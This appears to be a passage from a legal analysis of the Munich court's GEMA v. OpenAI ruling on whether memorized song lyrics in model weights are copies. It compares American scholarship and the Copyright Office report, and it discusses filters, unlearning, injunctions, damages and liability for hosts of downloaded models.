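Other commentators accept the Munich court's central claim that a memorized lyric can be a copy before anyone sees it. According to Förster's April 2026 slides, the legal scholar Hofmann found the court's treatment of the model "im Kern überzeugend" (convincing at its core) in the German copyright journal ZUM. Peukert objects in the same journal that the output is not settled until the model generates it, and that the court artificially split a single event, from prompt to answer, into two.

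The objection about splitting is weak, because OpenAI had finished training the models before GEMA's lawyers entered any prompts. The objection about inconsistent output is harder to answer, because if a lyric appears in only some answers, a court has to decide how reliably the model must produce it before the weights count as a copy.

The Munich judges drew on German scholarship that predates the lawsuit. They credit Wandtke with recognizing as early as 2019 that a model could infringe the reproduction right (paragraph 166). They cite a 2024 article by von Welser for their point that it makes no difference if a work is fixed only as probabilities (paragraph 183). Förster's reading list also includes work by Konertz and Schönhof on how neural networks encode data, and by Apel and Kleinert on word-for-word memorization. In *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, Dornis, Ginsburg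 and Lucchi (2026) compare the ruling with American fair use cases and assess both against the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty.

In its July 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno, LG München I (2026) again forbade a developer to reproduce songs by storing them as parameters in a model. Because the same court issued both rulings, the second adds little independent support for the view that weights can hold a copy.

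### Why the copy would come before the output

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), which the Munich judges cited to rule out chance, also contains the best-known argument for the judges' view that weights can hold a copy. Under its definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.

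Under this definition, the copy must come from the model, so output dictated by the prompt is not evidence of memorization. The copy must be nearly exact, which rules out a summary, and substantial, which rules out a stock phrase. It must also match a specific training example. For example, Cooper and Grimmelmann used ChatGPT to make pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The pictures may raise copyright problems, but no such scene exists in the films, so the model cannot have memorized it.

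The word "reconstruct" makes the definition broad, because it covers any method of getting the text out and not only ordinary prompting.

Cooper and Grimmelmann then argue that training sets the weights and a prompt doesn't change them, so if an answer contains a long passage that the prompt did not supply, the information must already have been in the weights. They call regurgitation a symptom of memorization, not its cause. Physicists likewise infer a black hole from its effects on nearby matter, and their observation doesn't create it.

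Google Books shows how a copy can exist without any output. Google scanned whole books but lets users see only snippets of about an eighth of a page. It permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. Users can't see the withheld pages, but Google's database contains them. Cooper and Grimmelmann admit the analogy to models is imperfect because a model stores information differently.

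When The New York Times sued OpenAI over its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of reasoning. He joked that a toothpick infringes too, since anyone who measures it precisely enough and converts the number into text can find the day's lead article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the measuring instructions would contain the article and the toothpick would contribute nothing. The right instructions can produce any text from a toothpick, but short prompts extract only some texts from a language model, so a successful extraction is informative about what the model contains.

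American law defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate a work. A computer drive holding the film *Barbie* is a copy of it even if the owner has lowered the resolution and changed the file format. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is, in the same legal sense, a copy of the works it has memorized.

Cooper and Grimmelmann do not conclude that the developer is liable. American courts have often treated internal copies that no user sees as fair use, and they think fair use is a better way to protect a developer than denying that there is a copy. OpenAI cannot use that defense in Munich, because German law has specific exceptions and no general fair use defense.

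### The US Copyright Office

The U.S. Copyright Office adopted much of this argument in its May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which summarizes comments from both sides. OpenAI told the Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships among tokens. Universal Music pointed to 500 examples from a lawsuit against Anthropic in which simply asking for the lyrics of popular songs produced nearly identical copies. GEMA later relied on the same kind of test.

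The Office answers that a statistical pattern can be very specific. It mentions an experiment with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. Given "Colorless", Meta's Llama 3 assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent and each following word more than 90 percent. It would therefore complete the sentence at least about once in seven attempts. General knowledge of English does not explain that, since few writers would put these words together except to quote Chomsky.

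The Office concludes that if a model can generate a training example, or something substantially similar, without the user supplying the expression, that expression must exist in some form in the weights. In that case, it sees a "strong argument" that copying the weights involves the reproduction right. The weights are fixed because the numbers stay the same until further training, and software can make the work perceptible. German law has very similar requirements of fixation and indirect perceptibility.

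The Office's test is whether the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. Under this test, the model could contain a copy of a work even if it rarely outputs the text. How often the model memorizes and how easily users can extract the memorized text may matter later, for fair use.

American courts had given the Office little guidance. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge called it "nonsensical" to claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations of the authors' books, but the authors had not alleged that the models could output their text. In Andersen v. Stability AI, a suit by visual artists, another judge allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had used a model it had not trained. He found it sufficient that the artists alleged protected elements remained in the model. The Office agrees that this difference in the allegations matters, but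 neither judge had to decide whether a model was a copy.

The report also has limited authority. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025) notes that the Copyright Office released it one day after the Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress and one day before the administration reportedly dismissed the head of the Office. The report was a "pre-publication" version, and in July 2025 HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) considered it unclear whether the report would become the Office's policy. Lemley and Cooper still cite the pre-publication version in 2026, and they object that the Office offered no case law for its view of the weights.

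### What American law leaves open

Lemley and Cooper accept that models can memorize works, but they doubt that memorization always produces a copy in the legal sense. They first point out that the US Copyright Act's definitions contradict each other. A copy is an object in which a work is "fixed", and a work is fixed when someone embodies it in an object "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, only an authorized copy is a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have ignored this problem, but Lemley and Cooper see it as a reason not to expect the Act's wording to settle a new question.

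The Act requires that the embodiment be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a "transitory duration". Lemley and Cooper infer that a computer must store the work, not merely be able to generate it. That distinction is easy to apply to a text file but not to a model, because the model's weights stay the same while its answers vary.

Lemley and Cooper discuss Kelley v. Chicago Park District as a precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court held in 2011 that a garden was too changeable to be fixed. They think the court went too far, since gardeners can carry out the same planting plan again and get much the same result. A language model is easier to call fixed than a garden, because only its answers change.

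Video games also look different each time someone plays them, yet courts have found their images and sounds to be fixed. But these games combine pictures that are already in the software. In *No Man's Sky*, by contrast, an algorithm generates a new planet when the player arrives. Lemley and Cooper expect that a court would not consider such a planet to be stored in the game beforehand.

A word processor such as Microsoft Word provides every letter in *Hamlet*, but a user has to type the whole play to get it out. The user needs only a file name to open a saved copy. Lemley and Cooper regard how much information a user must put in as a key difference between the two. GEMA's evidence is strong by that measure, because a song title is about as short as a file name.

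### The functional test

From these comparisons, they predict that American courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract it "with relatively little effort".

Their clearest example is *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B. Given any 50-token passage from the book, the model has a more than 95 percent probability of producing exactly the next 50 tokens. They think a court would probably find a copy in the model, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for making one. They see no copy of *Sandman Slim*, which the model also trained on but does not reproduce.

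Between these extremes are works that come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. For these works, Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a decision tree in which every token is a fork. If one path in 1,000 leads to the protected text, they find it odd to say that the model stores that text but not the texts on the other 999 paths. If every possible path counted, one computer would store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that the model has only the ingredients of the text, and that it creates the copy when it generates the text.

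This argument would also rule out a copy when a model generates *Harry Potter*, because the tree has countless other paths there too, yet Lemley and Cooper expect a court to find a copy in that case. Memorized text differs from other text in how much probability the model concentrates on it. Lemley and Cooper recognize this when they note that, in 1,000 attempts, a memorized passage might have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other 999 answers has one in 100 million. In another 1,000 attempts, the passage would probably come up again and the other answers would not.

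They also rely on rulings about buffers, which briefly hold small pieces of data while a computer processes them. In the Cablevision case, an appeals court found that data held for 1.2 seconds was not fixed. That reasoning fits the text a model is generating, but it fits the weights badly because a company may keep them on its servers for years.

Cooper's position has narrowed since his essay with Grimmelmann, which treated every memorized work as a copy in the legal sense. He and Lemley now say that a model may contain enough information to generate a work without containing a persistent copy of it. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves courts to draw a line on a continuous scale, and Lemley and Cooper do not propose a numerical threshold.

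Lemley has worked for AI developers, although he had no clients as of July 2026. His past work is relevant because the functional test would spare developers from liability for copies of weakly memorized works. But the article also concedes that a model made by Meta, his former client, probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, which is an inconvenient conclusion for a defense lawyer.

### Why its proponents find the test unsatisfying

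Lemley and Cooper present the functional test as a prediction, not a recommendation. They object to it partly because it gives no general answer. Llama 3.1 70B may contain a copy of a book that an earlier Llama model does not, so courts would have to examine each work in each model. Developers can't easily do this in advance. Lemley and Cooper say testing about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of processor time.

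If researchers find an easier extraction method next year, a model's weights might then count as holding a copy of a work that nobody can extract today, even though the weights haven't changed.

If a model contains a copy, the consequences may be out of proportion to the harm. Making the model may infringe copyright even if it never outputs the work. Everyone who copies the weights also copies the work, which matters most for developers who publish their models. The Copyright Office reports that users downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to expose these developers to more liability than companies that keep their weights private, but one reason is that a company can no longer filter a model's output or take back the weights after publishing them.

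A court could soften these results by treating a copy that hardly anyone can extract as trivial, as courts have done with artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend existing law, and they cite a study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz that found the triviality argument usually fails. Lemley and Cooper consider fair use more promising, especially if the copy only helps the model generate new text and never appears in an answer.

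Lemley and Cooper would prefer to ignore what is in the weights and ask whether the model generates infringing output. They would delete the word "reproduced" from the American definition of a copy, so that it covers only works that people can perceive or that someone communicates. Guadamuz's output rule is very similar, but Lemley and Cooper think the United States would need a new law or a new reading of the old one, and they don't trust Congress to improve the Copyright Act if it reopens the statute.

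### How the Munich test differs

The Munich judges also considered how easily the lyrics came out, but they treated simple prompts only as a way to prove memorization, not as a condition for it (LG München I, paragraph 171). Lemley and Cooper make ease of extraction part of the definition of a copy, whereas the judges accepted that a work can be a copy even if it is difficult to perceive (paragraph 189).

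Under the Munich approach, if a lyric is in the weights, it has been there since the end of training, and a new method only provides evidence of it. This avoids the odd result that an unchanged file becomes a copy when researchers improve their methods.

A low threshold for how easily the work must come out has harsher consequences in Germany than in the United States. An American judge who finds a copy in a model can still consider under fair use whether anyone is likely to see it. After the Munich judges found a copy, they considered a short list of exceptions and held that none applied. A German court that wants to spare developers liability for barely extractable text would have to narrow the concept of reproduction or wait for lawmakers to add an exception.

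### Three cases

The two tests give the following answers in cases of increasing difficulty.

| Case | Munich court | Lemley and Cooper |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a lyric on a plain request | Copy | Copy of the parts that come out |
| A passage appears once in 40 tries | Probably a copy | Depends on why it is rare |
| Only someone with the weights and the original text can recover a passage | Probably no copy, but paragraph 189 is unclear | No copy |

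Under both tests, the model contains a copy in GEMA's case, where a plain request produced the lyrics. Lemley and Cooper would count only the portions that someone can extract, so a four-line match such as the one for "Männer" would make the model a copy of only those lines, not the whole song. An American court might also consider such a short passage too trivial to infringe.

For the passage that appears once in 40 tries, the other 39 outputs also matter. A 35-token passage comes out whole about that often if each correct token has a probability of 0.9. About half of all attempts would then be near-matches, so most readers would recognize the song far more often than once in 40 tries.

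The figure also depends on the decoding settings. If the system always takes the most probable token, the same weights produce the passage every time. At a temperature of 0.5, with the remaining probability split between two wrong tokens at 8 and 2 percent, they produce it in about three attempts out of four. Lemley and Cooper note that methods without randomness can often recover even passages whose probability is only 0.1 percent. Under their test, the model would probably contain a copy of this passage despite the 39 failures.

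The same one-in-40 figure can have another cause. The model may produce the right opening word only 2.5 percent of the time, but then continue the verse almost perfectly. Removing the randomness would not produce the verse, because the model would always start with a wrong word. But a user who typed the right first word would get the rest nearly every time. That takes little effort for anyone who knows how the song begins, so a court applying the functional test could again find a copy.

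The functional test is hardest to apply when no simple setting or short hint makes the model more likely to output the passage. Lemley and Cooper treat works that take a "handful" of attempts as clear cases and those that take hundreds or thousands as part of a doubtful middle, so a work that takes forty attempts falls between the two groups.

The Munich judges would probably find a copy in each version. They required the model to be able to generate "statistically likely" sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyric (paragraph 183). A chance of one in 40 is very high for one particular sequence of 35 tokens, though it may not sound likely. It also matters in practice, because about 2,500 of every 100,000 people who asked a popular service for the passage would receive it. A claimant should still report all 40 attempts, so that the court can see whether the failures were near-misses.

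The last case is a passage that the model has learned but almost never outputs. For some books, researchers can distinguish a memorized 50-token passage from an unseen one even if its probability is only 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, sampling at random would take more than 3,000 years on average to produce such a passage. Somebody with the weights and the original text can measure that probability in an instant by running the passage through the model, but the words she reads come from her own copy.

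Lemley and Cooper's test clearly excludes this passage, which would also fail the Copyright Office's condition that the user must not have supplied the expression.

The Munich judgment is less clear, because paragraph 189 allows for special knowledge, which, read broadly, could include the original text. The better reading excludes that text, because someone who must feed in the whole lyric has recovered nothing from the weights. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is also not a statistically likely output under paragraph 183.

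The answer changes if she uses only the first half of the original and the model supplies the second. The second half then comes from the weights, and under either test there is a good case for treating it as a copy.

Cooper and Grimmelmann would leave open the possibility that a better method will one day recover the whole passage. They compare such text to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79, which were too fragile to unroll. Scholars have recently read parts of them with X-ray scans and machine learning, although the writing had been there all along. The comparison supports treating a hidden text as a copy, but only if someone can read it without already knowing it, as the scholars did. Until someone finds a comparable method for model weights, a songwriter could prove that the model had learned from the passage, but not that anyone could read it in the weights.

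## What changes with the place of the infringement

A lyric that appears in a chatbot's answer may have been copied three times: into the training corpus, the model's weights and the answer. If a songwriter wins a claim over the answer, a filter might be enough to comply with the court's order, but an order covering the weights may force the developer to train a new model. The table compares the three copies under German law. Its middle column applies only if weights can hold a copy, as the Munich judges found.

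| | Training copies | Copy in the model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Copying the lyric into a training corpus | Fixing the lyric in the weights, or copying those weights | Offering the lyric to users and storing it in their devices and chat histories |
| Where and when | Where the developer compiles the corpus, before training | Where training takes place, then on every server that receives the weights | Where users receive the answer and where servers store it |
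| Who commits it | Whoever compiles the corpus | The developer and anyone who copies the weights | Normally the chatbot's operator, perhaps a user who provokes the answer |
| What the claimant must prove | The lyric was in the corpus and the copying took place in Germany | The model can recognizably reproduce the lyric | The answer contains original parts of the lyric, and the operator is responsible |
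| Possible exceptions | Text and data mining without a valid opt-out; research | None, according to the Munich court | Quotation, pastiche or private copying, depending on the use |
| What an order would forbid | Copying the lyric into a corpus | Reproducing the lyric in a model | Giving users the lyric, even in part or altered |

### Servers and borders

German copyright covers only acts in Germany, so compiling a corpus and training a model in California does not infringe it. German law does apply to the chatbot's answers when users in Germany see them. It also applies to copies of the weights on servers in Germany, and LG München I noted that one of OpenAI's servers was there (paragraph 4). If the weights contain "Bochum", copying them onto that server copied the song in Germany, wherever the model was trained.

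The judges did not state that last step. They applied German law because GEMA sought protection for Germany (paragraph 157), and they placed the copying in the training phase (paragraph 167). But they did not say where OpenAI had trained the models or treat the transfer to the German server as a separate act. OpenAI could raise this on appeal, since training in another country would not infringe German copyright. GEMA can reply that copying a file that contains a lyric is also a reproduction, but the appeal court may still have to add this step to the reasoning.

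OpenAI could also take the weights off the German server and serve German users from another European country. The German claim over the weights would then probably not cover future use, although OpenAI would remain liable for past copying. GEMA could sue again in the country where the servers are, because Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive applies throughout the EU, but it would have to persuade a new court that weights can hold a copy, unless the EU's Court of Justice had already decided the question. If OpenAI moved the weights out of Europe, GEMA would have only its claim over the answers.

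The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in language models and does not specify a location. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the judgment as forbidding OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. That wording is not in the order, but it gives a fair idea of how far German copyright reaches.

### What a filter leaves in place

OpenAI could comply with the part of the order that concerns ChatGPT's answers by using an output filter, which compares each answer with protected texts and blocks it if they match. The filter would have to catch altered versions as well as exact matches, because the order covers both.

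The filter would leave the weights unchanged. Bird & Bird expect that providers may have to combine filters and internal guidelines on outputs with licensing or retraining. Only licensing and retraining deal with the copy in the model.

Filters also make the copy in the weights harder to prove. JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* reports that the parties disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions of the chatbot also infringe copyright. If a new version refuses to give the words of "Männer", GEMA loses the kind of evidence that won the first case, but the lyric may still be in the weights. GPT-4.1's refusals, for example, hid some of what it had memorized of *Harry Potter*.

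GEMA could try to get around the filter. OpenAI might then argue that GEMA had provoked the output, but that defense would apply only to the claim over the output, not the claim over the weights.

### Removing a lyric from the weights

The surest way to remove a memorized lyric is to train a new model without it. Developers would like to avoid this expense by "unlearning" the text, which means changing an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. OpenAI claimed that this is not yet possible (paragraph 84), but that was not a finding by the court.

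One unlearning method continues training with the aim reversed, so that the correct next token becomes less probable. This might satisfy the Munich order without removing every trace of a lyric. Lowering the probability of each correct token from 0.99 to 0.5 would make a long passage practically impossible to produce, and the lyric would no longer be a "statistically likely" output in the judges' sense (paragraph 183). This is much easier than making the model identical to one never trained on the song.

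It is difficult to know whether the change worked for every prompt. A model might stop giving the lyric when a user names the song but continue it when a user types the first line, because the lyric is still in the weights. A developer would have to try many prompts and measure the token probabilities after each, and might still miss a prompt that produces the lyric. OpenAI said that it already adjusts its models after training to prevent unwanted outputs (paragraph 83), but such adjustments may only train a model to refuse.

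Retraining can also fail to remove a text. Liu and colleagues found that a new model can still learn it from near-copies left in the training data, so a developer that wanted to exclude "Über den Wolken" would have to find the faulty transcriptions as well as the correct ones.

### The orders against OpenAI

The court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction, or order detention of up to six months. Any fines would go to the state, not to GEMA. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany by the time of the judgment, but the court still granted the injunction because German courts presume that an infringer may repeat the infringement. OpenAI could have rebutted this presumption only by signing an unconditional promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty, and it had not done so (paragraph 221).

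The injunction names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as examples, and the judges expected OpenAI to work out whether similar conduct falls under the ban (paragraph 136). OpenAI could therefore breach the injunction with a later model. But the injunction covers only the nine lyrics, so other songwriters can cite the ruling as a precedent but can't enforce the injunction for their own songs.

The injunction also forbids acts of copying and does not expressly require OpenAI to delete a model. GEMA did not ask for the weights to be destroyed, which is a separate remedy under German law. But OpenAI could hardly keep using an infringing model in Germany without making new copies, because a computer has to load the weights into working memory to produce an answer.

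OpenAI must also tell GEMA how often and to what extent it used the lyrics, and how much revenue it earned from this. The figures must go back to the day each of the two companies started offering ChatGPT in Europe. GEMA needs them to calculate damages, which the court awarded in principle without setting an amount (paragraphs 293 and 294). JUVE Patent's headline that OpenAI must pay a license fee is therefore premature, although German law allows claimants to base damages on what a reasonable license would have cost.

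The place of the infringement will affect that calculation. If only the answers infringe, the obvious starting point is the number of answers that contained the lyrics. If the weights infringe too, every subscriber in Germany was using a model with the nine lyrics in it, including those who never asked for lyrics. That could make much more of OpenAI's revenue relevant, but nine songs can account for only a tiny part of what people pay for ChatGPT. The judgment gives no method for dividing the revenue.

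Once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the orders in a quarter-page notice in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI must pay 80 percent of the costs of the case, and €4,620.70 plus interest for GEMA's warning letter.

GEMA can enforce the injunction or the disclosure order before the appeal is decided, but it would first have to provide security of €200,000 for each part of the injunction and €40,000 for disclosure. Early enforcement would be risky because German law makes a claimant pay for damage caused by enforcing a judgment that is later overturned. This may explain why neither company appears to have announced any enforcement by early December 2026.

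They do not appear to have announced a license either. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Der KI-Round-up* that elsewhere in the music business, the major companies and some slightly smaller ones now have agreements with several AI firms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA wants fees for training, for reproducing works in outputs and for what users then do with those outputs, such as publishing them. The judgment gives GEMA more bargaining power over the first two, though for training only if the model has memorized the work.

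### Negligence since 2021

The judges found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. Without that fault, GEMA could not have claimed damages. German law also lets an infringer who was not at fault pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, if obeying would cause it disproportionate harm. OpenAI wanted to do this but could not because it had been negligent (paragraphs 230 to 232).

German copyright law sets a strict standard of care, under which anyone who uses protected works must check carefully that they are allowed to. The judges held that OpenAI had known since the 2021 study of GPT-2 that its models could memorize training data and so might infringe copyright. They added that researchers who extracted training text from GPT-3.5 in 2023 had told OpenAI's parent company before publishing (paragraph 232). The 2021 study predates ChatGPT's launch, so the finding covers the whole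 period for which GEMA claims damages.

OpenAI would have a good answer to a charge of intent, because knowing about memorization in general is different from knowing that GPT-4 had memorized "Junge". But a foreseeable risk is enough for negligence, and well-known lyrics that appear on many websites are an obvious place to look for memorization. OpenAI could have tested its models with the same plain questions that GEMA's lawyers later asked.

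OpenAI's better argument was that the law was unclear. The judges agreed, but a mistake about the law excuses an infringer only if a careful person would have had no reason to expect the courts to disagree. The ordinary risk of losing a lawsuit is not enough. OpenAI also had not claimed that it took legal advice (paragraph 233).

This leaves developers very little room for honest mistakes in a new area of law, because whenever experts disagree, a developer has some reason to expect that a court might rule against it. The rule is easier to defend as a way of allocating risk. If a court finds a legally doubtful use unlawful, the company that earns money from it bears the loss instead of the songwriter. A developer sued only over its training corpus might have a somewhat better excuse, because most European commentators think the mining exception covers those copies.

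### Whether the injunction went too far

OpenAI argued that an injunction of uncertain scope might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany. It said this would be out of all proportion to an alleged infringement affecting a minor part of the service. It also said withdrawal would destroy economic value and harm people who use the technology in education, science and research (paragraph 112). Failing that, it wanted six months to develop a replacement (paragraph 113).

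German patent law expressly allows courts to refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. The Copyright Act has a similar rule for the destruction, recall and surrender of infringing copies, but none for injunctions. The judges left open whether the same principle applies to copyright injunctions, because they thought OpenAI's case would fail even if it did (paragraphs 226 and 227).

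The court reasoned that every injunction causes some hardship and that OpenAI had not shown exceptional hardship. The interests of ChatGPT's users counted only indirectly, and they could use other providers whose models were licensed or did not infringe. OpenAI could also take a license (paragraph 228). It had known of GEMA's complaint for over a year, twice as long as it said it needed to train a new model (paragraph 229).

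OpenAI's own timetable also weakened its position in the dispute over security. It wanted security from GEMA to cover the profits it would lose if it shut down its models for about 18 months, until the appeal hearing, plus the time the court would need to decide. The judges held that OpenAI had a duty to limit its losses and could train a new model in six months. They also found that it had not properly substantiated even six months of lost profit, because it had only claimed a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions (paragraphs 314 and 315). The supposed impossibility of unlearning did not help OpenAI here, because it could train a new model without the lyrics.

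The judges' answer is convincing for nine lyrics. There is also a reason they did not mention to doubt OpenAI's prediction that it would have to leave Germany. OpenAI might be able to comply by moving the weights to another country and filtering the model's answers.

The answer would be less convincing if many rightholders brought similar claims. If a different publisher proved every month that the current model had memorized one of its texts, and each replacement took six months to train, the developer could never replace models fast enough. A blanket license from GEMA would solve the problem for song lyrics, but GEMA cannot license novels or newspaper articles. A court might then have to decide the question that the Munich judges left open, and could consider payment a better remedy than an injunction.

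The judges' point about other providers also needs more support, because they named no comparable model that was free of memorized works or fully licensed. The extraction studies found far less memorization in some models than in others, but they suggest that famous texts are the hardest to keep out of a model. If all the leading models had memorized "Atemlos", users could not avoid the problem by switching providers.

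### Companies that download or host a model

A company that downloads published weights to its own server also copies any work they contain, as Lemley and Cooper point out for American law. On the Munich court's reasoning, the same is true in Germany, where fair use is not available as a defense. Suppose a company in Hamburg downloads a model that an American developer trained in the United States. German copyright law does not apply to the training, but the Hamburg company has made a copy of any memorized lyrics on a server in Germany. GEMA could seek an injunction against the company without proving fault. A filter would affect only the model's answers, not the copy in its weights, so the company would probably have to switch to another model or take a license.

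The company's responsibility for the answers is less certain. The judges held OpenAI responsible partly because of its role in training the models (paragraph 277), but the Hamburg company only operates one. It would still be the one giving the public access to the lyrics, and a user who names a song contributes no more to the answers than GEMA's lawyers did, so a court could reasonably hold the company liable.

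An individual who downloads the weights to a home computer for personal use might rely on the private copying exception. That exception does not cover copies made from an obviously unlawful source, but it is hard to call weights obviously unlawful while courts and scholars still disagree about them.

The law firm Härting advises companies to make sure the AI systems they use were lawfully trained and licensed, because rightholders can also bring claims against users. This advice makes most sense for companies that host a model themselves, since a company whose staff use ChatGPT in a browser makes no copy of the weights.

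A host has one possible defense that the judges denied to OpenAI. If it had no reason to suspect that the model contained protected works, and an injunction would cause it disproportionate harm, it could offer money instead of complying. But German law expects users of protected works to check their rights carefully, and after the publicity around the Munich judgment, a commercial host would find it hard to claim it was unaware of the risk.
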